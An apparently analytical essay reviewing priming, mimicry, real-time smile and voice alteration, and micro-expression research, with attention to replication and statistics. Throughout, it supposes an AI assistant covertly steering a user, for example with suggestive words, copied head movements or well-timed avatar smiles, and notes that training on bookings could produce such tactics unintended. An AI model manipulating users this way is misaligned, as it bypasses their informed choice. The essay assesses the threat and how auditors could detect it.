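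Selective reporting and flexible analysis seem the most likely reasons why the original studies found effects that most replications did not. Only one of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the 43 others, and the successful ones tended to be small. Defenders of priming could say instead that the original researchers have a skill that others lack, or that the effects depend on details of the setting that nobody has identified. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that more than 160 researchers took part in the 52 independent attempts, and that every attempt would have had to include, by accident, some detail that removes the effect. However, sceptics may have picked the weakest findings to test, and the independent teams covered only about 35 of the hundreds in the literature.

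A similar split appears in research on achievement priming, which uses words or pictures about success to improve performance. Studies by Gary Latham and his collaborators succeed 78% of the time, compared with 24% for studies from all other laboratories, according to Replication Index's *Gary Latham* (2026).

### How a pile of studies can average 0.35

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, seem to contradict the replications. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016) combined 352 effects from 133 studies in which people came across words connected to an action or a goal. The average effect size was 0.33 or 0.35, depending on the statistical model, and they concluded that publication bias had made little difference. *Priming Behavior* (2023), by Dai, Yang and colleagues, covered 862 effects from 351 studies, including studies that used pictures and broad themes such as God and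 money. The average effect size was 0.37, and it held up after several corrections for bias. Dolores Albarracín, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, worked on both meta-analyses.

Selective publication can produce an average like this from nothing. Suppose that researchers run 1,000 tests of primes that have no effect, with 28 people in each group, about the usual size in the original studies. Around 25 tests will be significant in the predicted direction by chance. With groups that small, a result is significant only if the effect size is at least 0.54, so these 25 will average about 0.64. The other 975 will average almost exactly zero. If journals publish all 25 successes and only 20 of the rest, the published average is:

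(25 × 0.64 + 20 × 0) ÷ 45 ≈ 0.36

This example requires 955 unpublished tests alongside the 45 published ones, which is hard to believe. Flexible analysis makes the numbers more realistic, because a researcher who can drop awkward participants, try several outcomes or stop when the result looks good will get false positives more often. If one test in five succeeds that way, 125 tests yield the same 25 successes, and only 80 results have to go unpublished. A small true effect in some of the studies would lower the number of unpublished results further. Statistical corrections can be used to estimate what is missing from the published record, but the estimates can be badly wrong when nobody knows how researchers selected their results.

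Schimmack criticizes Dai and colleagues' analysis in Replication Index's *Priming*. Only three of the 224 reports they used mentioned preregistration, and the preregistered studies had an average effect of about 0.02. One of Dai and colleagues' corrections reduced the overall average effect to 0.29. The results also varied widely between studies. Schimmack argues that Dai and colleagues should have reported a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new study is likely to fall, and that this range would have included negative effects.

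He also argues that most of the data do not bear on unconscious influence. About 84% of the effects came from primes that people could see, and only 38% came from studies that questioned participants step by step about what they had noticed. A visible prime can affect behaviour in ordinary ways, for instance by hinting at what the experimenter wants.

Replication Index cites an earlier reanalysis of Weingarten and colleagues' studies, in which Sotola (2022) estimated that 12.4% of the significant results would replicate in an exact repeat and that as many as 83.8% could be false positives. Schimmack is a fierce opponent of priming research, and a figure from three preregistered reports would be weak evidence alone, but research on money priming has produced similar results. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (Shanks and Vadillo, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of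 246 money priming experiments, in which 62% of the standard studies but only 11% of the preregistered ones had positive results.

### Whether the replications were fair tests

*Who is Who in Social Psychology* (Replication Index, 2026) reports, disapprovingly, that Albarracín and her co-authors suggest in reply that replications suffer from a "reverse publication bias", because only failures to repeat a famous finding are news. *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology* (Baumeister, Bushman and Tice, 2023) makes the same point and cites a survey in which economics editors preferred failed replications to successful ones. This bias could well have distorted the set of small replications. It cannot explain the hostility results, because both projects fixed their protocol before collecting data and reported every laboratory's results, and the journal had accepted the 2021 study in advance.

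Baumeister and colleagues have another argument, which does apply to such projects. They argue that a researcher who supplies one of 29 samples to a paper that will be published whatever the results has less reason than someone testing a new theory to make sure that participants understand the task and care about it, and more reason to finish quickly. Large projects often discard 20% to 40% of their participants for inattention and similar failings, which they take as a sign that people were not engaged. If a prime works by activating a goal, it may have no effect on someone who is bored. They also found that replications with live social interaction had done much better than those in which people sat alone at a screen.

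The 2021 hostility study gives some support to the argument that disengaged participants may explain the failed replications. It excluded about a third of its participants, and more from the hostile group than from the neutral one. Finding that men are taller than women doesn't show that participants were engaged either, since a bored participant can still report their height. But McCarthy and colleagues did remove the people who failed the attention checks, and those who remained showed no clear effect. Studies with live interaction are also hard to interpret, because an experimenter in the room can pass on expectations, as apparently happened in Brussels. Baumeister and colleagues count over a dozen multi-laboratory failures for priming and no clear success. To re-establish the effect, an independent team would have to show it in engaged participants in a preregistered study.

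### Suggestive words and background images from a model

A multimodal model could easily copy these experiments. To get a woman to book the more expensive of two hotels, an assistant could use the words "silk", "marble" and "champagne" in small talk, or display the list of hotels over a faint picture of banknotes. Dai and colleagues describe an experiment that put a barely visible image of $100 bills behind the instructions.

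The size of the threat depends on which estimate of the average effect is right. If 50 out of 100 people would book the more expensive hotel without priming, an effect size of 0.37 would raise that number to about 64. The average effect in the independent replications was between −0.03 and 0.03, which would keep the number between 49 and 51. The replication estimate is more trustworthy because it comes from larger studies with less room for selection. However, it covers only the primes that researchers happened to test, so it does not prove that every possible prime is ineffective.

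In a fund-raising call centre, employees who saw a background photograph of a woman winning a race raised nearly 30% more money. An early meta-analysis of such workplace studies found an average effect of 0.68. Shanks and Vadillo point out that this is twice the 0.34 that another meta-analysis found for openly giving people a goal, and it would be odd if a background picture worked better than an instruction. When they redid the analysis with 13 effects from 683 people, they found signs of publication bias and samples too small to be reliable. A recent meta-analysis found no overall effect from pictures of watching eyes, which supposedly make people behave better.

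Telling the woman that the more expensive hotel is quieter is therefore a more promising way for an assistant to steer her booking than priming her with everyday words. This is ordinary persuasion, and she can read the claim and check it.

A model trained on bookings could still search for primes far faster than psychologists have. It might try thousands of word lists on millions of users and keep those that seem to increase bookings. Like the journals, it would select some results that were due to chance. Among 1,000 useless lists, about 25 would look helpful by luck, and a system that rewarded them would fill its answers with words that have no effect, such as "champagne". A company could weed these out by testing the winners again on new users. A list that kept working would be better evidence for priming than most of the published literature.

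This kind of priming is easier to detect than a change in tone of voice, because a transcript preserves the words and a screenshot preserves the picture. Software could count how often words on one theme appear near each hotel's name. People are less reliable. In the first Brussels experiment, only four students in the primed group said the sentences were about old people. But when Doyen and colleagues showed the primed group four pictures and asked which kind of person the puzzle might have been about, they chose the old person more often than chance. Raters would probably detect priming more often if asked a specific question like that than if asked "Did you notice anything odd?"

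## Virtual agents that copy a listener's movements

An animated face on a screen can respond to the person watching, for example by copying their movements, whereas a list of old-age words is the same for every reader. People in conversation tend to pick up each other's postures, gestures and expressions, and *The Chameleon Effect* (Chartrand and Bargh, 1999) gave this habit its name. Such copying, called mimicry, is an unnoticed cue. If the woman booking a hotel tilts her head and the assistant's avatar tilts its own a few seconds later, she might like the avatar more, or trust its recommendation more, without knowing why.

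Chartrand and Bargh claimed that people copy others without meaning to and, separately, that people like those who copy them. Only the second claim has to be true for an avatar to persuade listeners by copying their movements.

### Copying others and being copied

To test the first claim, Chartrand and Bargh filmed 35 students as they described photographs with one accomplice and then with another. One accomplice kept rubbing their face and the other kept shaking a foot, and only one of the two smiled. Students smiled 1.03 times a minute with the smiling accomplice and 0.36 times with the other. They also rubbed their faces more with the face-rubber and shook their feet more with the foot-shaker, though the difference in foot shaking just missed statistical significance. Afterwards, no student mentioned noticing either mannerism.

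FORRT's *The chameleon effect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of this experiment, from 2022, in which participants copied smiling but not foot shaking or face rubbing. Förster, Felser and Röseler describe their preregistered study, *Replication of the Chameleon Effect (Chartrand & Bargh, 1999, Study 1)*, as a partial success and acknowledge limitations in how they ran it. Smiling is the least surprising of the three behaviours to replicate, since people return smiles out of politeness and often know they are doing it. The original evidence for foot shaking and face rubbing was also weaker, and the two judges who counted face rubs from the films agreed only moderately.

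Chartrand and Bargh ran a second experiment, with 72 students, to test whether copying makes people like the copier, which the replication did not examine. The accomplice mirrored the posture and movements of 37 students and sat in a relaxed, neutral position with the other 35. The mirrored group rated the accomplice's likeability at 6.62 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.91 in the other group, an effect size of about 0.56. Only one of the 37 noticed the copying, and she said it seemed normal.

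The accomplices did not know the hypothesis, but they knew which students they were copying and may have been warmer towards them. Outside judges watched recordings of 22 sessions, 11 with copying and 11 without, and found no difference in the accomplices' smiling, eye contact or friendliness. With so few sessions, they could have detected only a large difference.

### An agent with a four-second delay

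A person who copies a participant's movements in an experiment may know the hypothesis or become friendlier, and a computer avoids both problems. Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee of Stanford University therefore used a digital agent in *Digital chameleons* (2005). Participants wore a virtual reality helmet and saw the agent's head and shoulders as it argued for a campus security policy. For half of them, the agent repeated their own head movements four seconds later. For the others, it repeated the previous participant's head movements, so both groups saw natural human movement.

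Participants knew that the agent was artificial, but those it copied still found it more persuasive and more likeable. Jarrett (2005), in *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too*, reports that 69 students heard a 195-second talk and that eight noticed the copying. The agent copied only half of the students, so nearly a quarter of those it copied noticed.

Bailenson and Yee left these eight students out of the analysis, which may have made copying look more effective. The comparison group had no copying to notice, so only the copied group lost its most observant members, who may also have been the most irritated. With the remaining 61 students, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.7, but much less chance of detecting a small one. Copying may also have held listeners' attention, which would make them more likely to be persuaded. According to *When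 computers mimic us, we love what we hear* (2005), some of the listeners whom the agent did not copy turned so far away that it left their field of view, while those it copied generally kept it in sight.

### A positive result, then a null one

*Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016) reports two studies with a more conversational task. Participants took turns describing photographs with a life-sized avatar on a projector screen. One avatar copied the participant's head and torso movements after one or three seconds, and another replayed another person's recorded movements.

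In the first study, 50 people rated their rapport with the copying avatar at 0.69 on a sliding scale and with the other at 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for each. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and the data were about three times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none. But none of the other seven ratings, which included trust, similarity and the smoothness of the conversation, changed significantly.

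The second study was preregistered. Forty people of European or East Asian background each met four avatars, two of which copied their movements with a three-second delay. This time, copying had no significant effect on rapport, liking or trust, and it did not change behaviour either. When the avatars gave directions in a virtual maze, participants followed the advice of copying avatars on about 63% of trials and that of the other avatars on about 62.5%. Of all the measures, this one is the closest to the hotel booking.

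It is tempting to conclude that the second study refutes the first, but the samples are too small for that. The copying avatars' lead in rapport was 0.06 in the first study and about 0.015 in the second. The published test statistics imply standard errors of about 0.026 and 0.015. The two results therefore differ by 0.045, with a standard error of:

√(0.026² + 0.015²) ≈ 0.03

A gap of one and a half standard errors could easily arise by chance. The second study alone is compatible with anything from a slight loss of rapport to a gain of about 0.045, or 0.3 standard deviations. An effect as large as the 0.56 found in 1999 is therefore unlikely for an avatar's head and torso movements, but a small effect remains possible. Trust was also slightly higher for the copying avatars (p = 0.06).

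Hale and Hamilton calculated that 40 people gave them a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first study's, which looks too optimistic. In that study, the average difference in rapport was a third of the standard deviation of individual people's differences. A test in which 40 people each compared two avatars would detect an effect of that size about 53% of the time. Having each person meet two avatars of each kind reduces the noise, but could raise the chance to at most about 83%.

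Hale and Hamilton still have good reason for trusting the preregistered study more, because the first study tested eight ratings, and any of them could have given a positive result. If the ratings were independent and copying had no effect, at least one would reach significance about a third of the time.

Results from other experiments with virtual humans and robots are just as divided. *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated* (Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton, 2023) counts three positive, two mixed and two null results in seven papers. In one of the positive studies, Israeli participants felt more empathy for a Palestinian character who copied their posture. In one of the mixed studies, people trusted a copying agent more when planning a route but not when investing money. Research with human accomplices has also produced null results. *Only empathy-related traits, not being mimicked or endorphin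 release, influence social closeness* (Rauchbauer, Jank and colleagues, 2023) found that copying people did not make them more helpful or make them feel closer to the accomplice. A June 2026 blog post from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, *The chameleon effect*, still presents the liking effect as established, based on the 1999 paper.

### Why the results vary

Part of the effect may come from the behavior that researchers compare with copying. *Examining the Impact of Control Condition Design in Mimicry–Liking Link Research* (2025) describes an experiment in which accomplices interviewed 538 people. Participants liked an interviewer who copied them more than one who sat still or kept making repetitive movements, but no more than one who moved at random or one who had no instructions about movement. In the 1999 experiment, the comparison accomplice sat with both feet on the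 floor and their hands in their lap or on the photographs, so the students may have disliked that stillness rather than enjoyed being copied.

People may also respond to an agent simply because it reacts to them, even if it doesn't copy their movement. Wicher and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants lifted a hand or a foot, and a hand or foot on a screen moved in response either every time or half the time. Participants enjoyed the task more and were more willing to help the researcher when the screen responded every time. It made no difference whether the limb on the screen matched their own. In *Unpacking the Distinct Roles of Mimicry and Synchrony in Emotion Regulation*, Pruss, Alimardani and colleagues plan to separate the effect of copying from the effect of responding, using a virtual coach that runs on GPT-4o. In some conversations the coach will copy a movement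 after three to five seconds, and in others it will respond within two seconds with a different movement.

The direction of the copying seems to matter too. When someone turns her head to her left, an agent facing her can turn to its right, as her reflection would, or to its own left, which copies her movement anatomically. In *The Reverse Chameleon Effect* (Casasanto, Casasanto and colleagues, 2020), 117 people talked about groceries with a virtual man who copied their head movements in one of these ways or not at all. People he copied anatomically rated him lower than people he did not copy (p = 0.04). Ratings from those he mirrored were slightly higher than from those he did not copy, but not significantly so (p = 0.20). A developer who mixed up left and right might therefore make an avatar less likeable.

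Delay has a clearer effect on whether people notice than on whether they like the agent:

| Experiment | Delay | Noticed, out of those copied |
|---|---|---|
| Hale and Hamilton, first study | 1 second | 11 of 36 |
| Hale and Hamilton, first study | 3 seconds | 1 of 26 |
| Hale and Hamilton, second study | 3 seconds | 8 of 48 |
| Casasanto and colleagues | 2 seconds | 0 of 79 |
| *Digital chameleons* | 4 seconds | 8 of about 35 |

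The rates do not fall steadily with delay, partly because the studies used different tasks and questions. Casasanto and colleagues, for example, asked whether participants had noticed anything about the agent's head movements only after two dozen other questions. Mirror copying, the kind that might please people, also seems to be the easiest to spot. In one experiment in *Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008), people noticed it more often than anatomical copying or copying on a different axis, such as a nod in response to a turn. Noticing something odd is different from recognising a machine. In another experiment from the same paper, people had to tell a human from a computer through a single dimension of movement. When the computer copied them, they did worse than chance, tending to take it for the human.

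Being copied may also lower self-esteem. For *Temporal Aspects of Mimicry and Costs of Mimicry* (2026), Hipsz, Muniak and colleagues interviewed 204 people in ten-minute video calls and repeated their words back to them in the first five minutes, the last five, throughout or not at all. Self-esteem afterwards, on a four-point scale, averaged 2.77 in the group copied early and 2.31 in the group copied late. This was the only difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People who were not copied averaged 2.60, not reliably different from either group, and those copied throughout averaged 2.48. If copying itself lowered self-esteem, ten minutes of it should have lowered it at least as much as five. The preregistered result suggests that timing matters, but it does not establish that copying harms people.

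### Copying by current AI systems

Early agents could copy head movements but could not hold a conversation. Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Listening and Mirroring*, combined the two abilities in a virtual reality counsellor whose words came from GPT-4o mini. The headset tracked the user's face and position. If the user smiled, lowered their brows, tilted their head by more than ten degrees or slouched, the counsellor did the same two to four seconds later. Twenty people talked to four versions of the counsellor, which either copied them or did not, and used either sympathetic or neutral wording.

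Sympathetic wording was the most reliable way to make the counsellor seem empathetic. Copying was only marginally related to how human the counsellor seemed. Users who were copied more tended to rate the counsellor more highly, but this is weak evidence that copying raised the ratings, because the counsellor copied more when the user smiled more, and a user who smiles a lot is probably already enjoying the conversation. The rating scales covered empathy, positivity, humanness, eeriness and wording, but not whether users noticed the copying.

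A chatbot without a face can copy someone's writing. Researchers usually measure this with language style matching, which compares how often two people use small words such as pronouns and articles. For each type of word, the usual score is:

1 − |a − b| ÷ (a + b)

Here a and b are the percentages of each speaker's words that belong to that type. If pronouns make up 10% of the user's words and 6% of the chatbot's, the score is 1 − 4 ÷ 16 = 0.75. In human conversations, higher scores are correlated with better rapport, but the correlation does not show which causes which.

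In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) tested whether a chatbot could build rapport by matching users' style. In a preregistered experiment, 162 American adults chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that either kept a fixed style or adjusted its style to theirs at every turn. The adjusting chatbot did match users' style better over time, but users found it less satisfying than the fixed one (d = 0.35) and judged it to be *less* adaptive (d = 0.48). They apparently noticed a problem without recognising it as copying. Brandt and Wang suggest that the changes in style made the chatbot seem inconsistent. A smoother version might do better, but the result is evidence against the idea that matching a user's wording automatically builds rapport.

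Chatbots already match their users' language in ordinary use, sometimes openly. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who sought emotional support from generative AI, describes one who wrote "lol" and received a reply that began with "LOL". Others liked being addressed as "mate" or "brother". Any influence these words had on users would have gone unrecognised, but the study had no comparison group to establish whether there was any.

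*PRISM* (2026) presents a speech system that analyses how the user is speaking before it replies. If the user sounds unsure or pauses often, the system softens its prosody and adds short pauses after punctuation. It also chooses which emotion to convey, so it does more than copy the user. The paper shows that a voice model can tailor its rhythm to one listener, but not that this makes the listener easier to persuade.

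People also copy machines. *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (2025) reviews evidence that speakers shift their pitch, loudness and pace towards those of an artificial partner. The effect on writing may be weaker. In *Mind the Style* (2026), people who used a navigation chatbot showed little sign of adopting its friendly or direct style.

### Detecting a copying agent

A rater who watches only the avatar cannot tell whether it is copying anyone, because its head tilts look ordinary and are mimicry only if the user has just made the same movements. The rater would need to see both sides of the conversation and compare movements several seconds apart. Many participants failed to make that comparison even when the movements were their own.

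Software can do this more reliably. It can measure the angle of both heads many times a second and calculate how closely the avatar's movements match the user's at delays of up to, say, ten seconds in either direction. An avatar that copied the user with a fixed four-second delay would produce a sharp peak at four seconds. A peak at minus four seconds would mean the user was copying the avatar. A developer could blur the peak by varying the delay, as one earlier study did at random between half a second and four seconds, so the software would also need to match individual movements. People normally copy each other to some extent in conversation, and an avatar trained on videos of people talking might learn to do the same without anyone intending it. The avatar's copying should therefore be compared with that of human listeners.

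The check also requires a recording of the user's face or movements, which many people would not want an app to keep. Copied wording is easier to audit because an ordinary transcript contains both sides of the conversation.

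## Smiles and voices altered during live conversation

Software can also influence a conversation between two people by changing what each sees or hears of the other. Suppose the woman looking for a hotel makes a video call to a receptionist in Lisbon, and the calling app widens his smile slightly on her screen. She could tell the difference if she saw the two versions side by side, so the smile is an unnoticed cue, not an unseen one. But she sees only the altered version, and the receptionist doesn't know that the app has changed his smile.

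### Sixty video dates

In *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) altered the smiles of 31 single people in their twenties during 60 four-minute video dates with one another. Software tracked each person's mouth and other facial features, reshaped them and redrew the skin fast enough for live conversation. It made the face look slightly more or less smiling for the whole date, whether the person was grinning, talking or listening. An experimenter adjusted the strength until the change was "subtle but visible". Participants saw their partner's altered face but never their own.

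In the four conditions, the software raised both smiles, lowered both, raised the man's and lowered the woman's, or did the reverse. Each participant was supposed to have one date in each condition.

This design can support a causal claim because the software, not attraction, created the difference in smiling. On an ordinary date, people who like each other smile more, so a link between smiling and attraction could run in either direction. However, each person met a different partner in each condition, and some partners are more attractive than others, so the analysis had to separate the effect of the condition from differences between the people.

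Participants answered four questions on seven-point scales, first from a photograph of their partner and again after the date. Arias-Sarah and colleagues took the change between the two answers and split it up with a social relations model:

change in A's rating of B = overall average + A's usual generosity + B's usual popularity + what is particular to A and B + error

A woman's warmth towards a man is weak evidence about their four minutes together if she warms to every man she meets and every woman warms to him. So the researchers analysed the part of the warmth that was specific to the pair.

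Attraction was highest when the software raised both smiles. It was more than 0.55 standard deviations higher than on mismatched dates, where the software raised one smile and lowered the other (p < 0.004), but the paper reports no such difference between raising both smiles and lowering both. Matching seems to have mattered more than the amount of smiling for the quality of the conversation. People rated conversations higher than on mismatched dates even when the software lowered both smiles (d > 0.5). They also thought their partner liked them more when the software had raised the partner's smile, by 0.33 points (standard error 0.13).

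The alterations made no reliable difference to participants' ratings of how much their partner had smiled. Participants apparently responded to the smiles without noticing that their partner was smiling more or less than usual.

The alteration to a participant's own face also affected that participant's ratings, even though the participant could not see it. The natural explanation is a feedback loop in which the partner sees a warmer face and behaves more warmly, and the participant responds to that behaviour. The researchers looked for signs of this and found no evidence that people copied the artificial smiles. Men's voices did change when they spoke to women whose smiles the software had raised. Two formants, resonances that depend on the shape of the mouth and throat, rose by about 45 hertz. Women's voices did not change, and neither did anyone's pitch.

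Arias-Sarah and colleagues also measured synchrony, or how closely the two partners' happy expressions rose and fell together, allowing a delay of up to five seconds. Perhaps surprisingly, synchrony was highest when the software lowered both smiles. Raising the woman's smile reduced the synchrony score by 0.10, and altering the man's made no difference. The software cannot have produced this result directly, because it shifted each smile by a constant amount and didn't change its timing. After seeing the data, the researchers guessed that people may have worked harder to build rapport with someone who looked unimpressed, but they also note that an earlier study of blind dates found no link between synchronised smiling and attraction.

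### How far to trust the result

After the dates, Arias-Sarah and colleagues tested in three stages whether participants had noticed the alterations. Participants first rated the sound and picture quality, then said whether the video link had given a fair impression of each person. Finally, the researchers told them that software had altered some people's smiles and asked how sure they were that this had happened to them. From the answers, the comments and transcripts of the dates, the researchers concluded that nobody had consciously noticed.

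Asking in stages makes sense because the early questions give people a chance to mention something odd before anyone suggests it. But the last question described the alteration as "not easy to detect", which encourages participants to say they don't know. The software also altered every face on every date. Without some unaltered dates, there is no false-alarm rate, so d′ can't be calculated. The experiment shows that people did not spontaneously notice the change, but it does not show that they would have missed it if they had been looking.

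The sample is small. The researchers planned for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the usual 5% threshold. But they compared the four conditions in pairs and rightly used a stricter threshold of 0.008, at which 31 people give only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference that size. A difference had to be larger than about 0.51 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Differences that pass such a strict threshold in a small study tend to be overestimates, so the true effect on attraction is probably smaller than the measured 0.55.

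The study also tested each of four ratings for the effect of a participant's own altered smile, the partner's, and the combination, which makes 12 tests before counting those on synchrony or voices. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. The combined effects on attraction (p = 0.001) and conversation quality (p = 0.0001) would survive a correction for 12 tests, but the effect on feeling liked (p = 0.01) would not.

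Two people on the same date also share a conversation, so their ratings are not independent. If partners had always agreed, the effective sample would be 60 dates rather than about 120 ratings, and the p-value for attraction would rise to about 0.03. The synchrony result has a similar weakness because the main analysis included both the altered and the unaltered recording of each date. The effect remained when the researchers used only the unaltered recordings, but its p-value of less than one in a billion is weaker evidence than it looks.

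No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The University of Glasgow's *AI facial filters have the ability to change who we find attractive* (2024) nevertheless calls the effects "so powerful" that they changed how participants spoke and mirrored each other. It is fairer to say that a slight, unnoticed change to two smiles can probably affect how a conversation goes, but nobody has yet measured the size of the effect well. According to Science News' *Smiles tweaked by AI can boost attraction, a speed-dating study shows*, the team next wants to alter gender, gaze and age, and to study settings such as job interviews. It has released its video platform as free software, so other laboratories could repeat the experiment.

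### Hearing your own voice made happier

Some of the same researchers had earlier altered how speakers heard their own voices. In *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states*, Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had people read a short story aloud while listening to themselves through headphones. Software made the voice in the headphones sound happier, sadder or more afraid. Participants rated their mood before and after reading, and did not know that the mood questions and the reading were part of the same experiment.

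*DAVID* (Rachman, Liuni and colleagues, 2017) describes the software, which measures pitch changes in cents (hundredths of a semitone). A shift of c cents multiplies the pitch by 2^(c/1200). The "happy" setting raises the pitch by 50 cents, so a voice at 200 hertz moves to about 206. It also makes the sound brighter and adds a quick swoop in pitch at the start of each phrase. The "sad" setting lowers the pitch by 70 cents, to about 192 hertz, and makes the sound darker. The "afraid" setting adds a tremble of about 8.5 cycles a second. Processing takes less than 20 milliseconds, short enough for people to go on reading normally.

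Jean-Julien Aucouturier explained in Science Friday's *The Emotive Power of Voice* that about 100 people took part and 16 said they could tell that something had changed their voice. The share was presumably higher among people whose voices were altered, because the experiment also had a control group. People who heard a happier voice reported more positive moods than the controls, and those who heard a sadder voice reported sadder moods. Neither Science Friday nor a later review by the same laboratory mentions a corresponding shift for the frightened voice.

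Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat even slightly, also changed. Participants cannot easily fake this to please an experimenter. But skin conductance measures arousal, which both happiness and fear can raise, so the evidence that moods shifted in the same direction as the voice comes mainly from what participants reported.

Aucouturier and colleagues conclude that people do not constantly check whether their voice matches what they feel, but seem to listen to themselves much as they listen to others and infer their mood partly from what they hear. The result also fits ordinary emotional contagion, in which a cheerful voice cheers up whoever hears it. Leaving out the 16 who noticed creates the same problem as in the masked-word experiments, since some of those who remained may have suspected something without mentioning it.

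### What gives an altered voice away

People normally hear their own voice partly through the bones of the skull, so any recording sounds slightly wrong to them, and they can easily explain away an odd-sounding version. In *VoiceMorph*, Shimizu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used AI to blend the voices of 21 people with those of strangers of similar background, in steps of 1%, and played them the clips in random order. On average, people stopped recognising the voice as their own once it was 35% of the way to the stranger's (95% confidence interval 31% to 38%).

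This test is easier to pass than it may appear, because someone can accept a voice as hers and still think it sounds off, and participants were judging recordings, not hearing themselves speak. They also knew from the consent form that some clips were manipulated. Older people tolerated more blending, but with 21 participants and a p-value of 0.048, that finding needs to be tested in a larger study.

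*Beyond Correlation* (Arias, Rachman and colleagues, 2020) reviews the Paris laboratory's voice experiments and lists what makes an alteration noticeable. Listeners notice more easily if they can compare the altered voice with the original. They may also become suspicious when the tone does not suit the words, such as when someone announces bad news cheerfully. A filter that raises every sentence by the same amount will sometimes cause this mismatch, because it does not adjust for what the speaker is saying.

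The same review describes an experiment in which actors playing patients telephoned a simulated medical call centre while software altered the resonances of their voices to suggest a larger or smaller body. Although the medical needs were identical, callers who sounded physically dominant got a higher grade of response and longer attention from the physicians, who also judged their cases more urgent. Choosing how to respond to a patient resembles booking a hotel more than rating a date does, and the physicians were trained to decide on medical grounds.

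### When people can see the processing

Most AI processing in video calls is less hidden. Common software can smooth a caller's skin, replace the room behind them or put a cartoon-like avatar in their place. Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, tested how this affects viewers in two preregistered experiments with 2,000 Americans in total. Each participant watched six clips of about 40 seconds, in which someone described a person they knew. Three of the descriptions were true and three were false. The clips appeared in a Microsoft Teams window in one of three forms: unaltered, retouched with a virtual background, or showing an animated avatar that resembled the speaker.

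In the first experiment each viewer saw only one kind of video. In the second, everyone saw two clips of each kind. Average trust in the speaker, on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

| Video | Viewers saw one kind | Viewers saw all three |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Retouched | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Avatar | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Viewers trusted speakers shown as avatars less, by about a tenth of a standard deviation when they saw only avatars and about three-tenths when they also saw real faces. Retouching made no reliable difference to trust in the first experiment and a small one in the second. This pattern would fit the idea that comparison makes alterations easier to notice, but for retouching, the difference between the two experiments was well within what chance could produce.

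Viewers did not become more likely to think a speaker was lying. They believed between 58% and 62% of the stories in every condition, although half were false. They became less confident in their judgements but no less accurate. Their accuracy had little room to fall because it was already close to chance. Only 289 people, or 14%, earned a bonus for judging at least five of the six clips correctly, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing.

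Daters felt more attraction after smiles were raised, whereas viewers trusted avatars less. One plausible reason is that viewers can see that an avatar is artificial and discount it, while the daters had no reason to discount a real person's smile. However, the two studies altered different things, and the avatar study used recorded clips that could not respond to the viewer.

Whether a partner responds in real time may also affect trust. In Diana, Juárez-Mora and colleagues' *How video calls affect mimicry and trust during interactions* (2023), people decided how much of €10 to entrust to a partner they met in person, on a video call or in a recording meant to seem live. They entrusted about as much on a video call as in person, and less with the recording. The analysis included only 20 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between video calls and in-person meetings.

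### What a generated face could add

A live filter can only alter what the person does. The smile filter shifted every expression by the same amount, so it could not add a smile at a chosen moment. The voice filter could not speed up speech, because that would require words the speaker had not yet said, and it could not raise the pitch at the end of a sentence without advance information about where the sentence would end. Rachman and colleagues point out that tempo, timing and sentence melody are important to emotional expression, and that their software changes none of them.

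A fully generated face and voice have none of these limits. An assistant's avatar could smile just as it named the second hotel, pause before the price and lower its pitch on the first hotel's name. It could also match its expression to its words, avoiding the mismatches that expose a filter. If a company trained the avatar on users' ratings or bookings, well-timed smiles could emerge without anyone designing them, because they slightly raised ratings or bookings.

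The dating experiment provides limited evidence about such an avatar because its clearest result came from altering both faces, and an assistant controls only its own. Widening the user's smile in the assistant's video input would achieve nothing unless the assistant reacted to it. The effect of the partner's smile alone on attraction was borderline (p = 0.05). A company that carries calls between people, however, could alter both sides without either caller knowing. Arias-Sarah and colleagues tested this kind of covert control over how other people perceive each other, which they call the "most dystopic scenario".

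A filter also leaves evidence that a generated face does not, because an auditor who obtained the original and altered recordings could compare them frame by frame. In the dating study, face-analysis software detected the raised and lowered smiles that participants' ratings did not reflect. A generated smile has no unaltered original to compare it with. To find out whether an avatar favours the second hotel, an auditor would have to collect many conversations, measure how much the avatar smiles as it names each hotel, and swap the order of the hotels to check that the smile depends on the hotel and not its place in the list.

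## Micro-expressions on human and computer-generated faces

The software in the dating experiment altered each smile for four minutes, whereas a micro-expression lasts between about 1/25 and 1/2 of a second. The American psychologist Paul Ekman made micro-expressions famous as signs of emotions that people are trying to hide. If he is right, an assistant with a camera could detect a flash of disappointment when it reads the woman a hotel's price, even if she says the price is fine. An avatar could also show her a micro-expression too brief for her to notice. The first risk depends on whether micro-expressions reveal feelings, and the second on whether seeing one changes what people do.

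*Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* (Matsumoto and Hwang, 2018) traces the idea of micro-expressions to Haggard and Isaacs, who studied films of psychotherapy sessions in the 1960s. Watching frame by frame, they saw patients go from a smile to a grimace and back within three to five frames, or 1/8 to 1/5 of a second, which they could not see at normal speed. The usual explanation is that separate parts of the brain control deliberate and spontaneous expressions. When someone suppresses a feeling, the two parts compete for control of the face, and the feeling shows briefly.

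Ekman and Wallace Friesen later wrote that micro-expressions last from 1/25 to 1/5 of a second. Matsumoto and Hwang object that nobody had measured this range. The films that Ekman and Friesen worked from ran at 24 frames a second, so a single frame lasted longer than the shortest duration they gave.

### From a lie to a readable face

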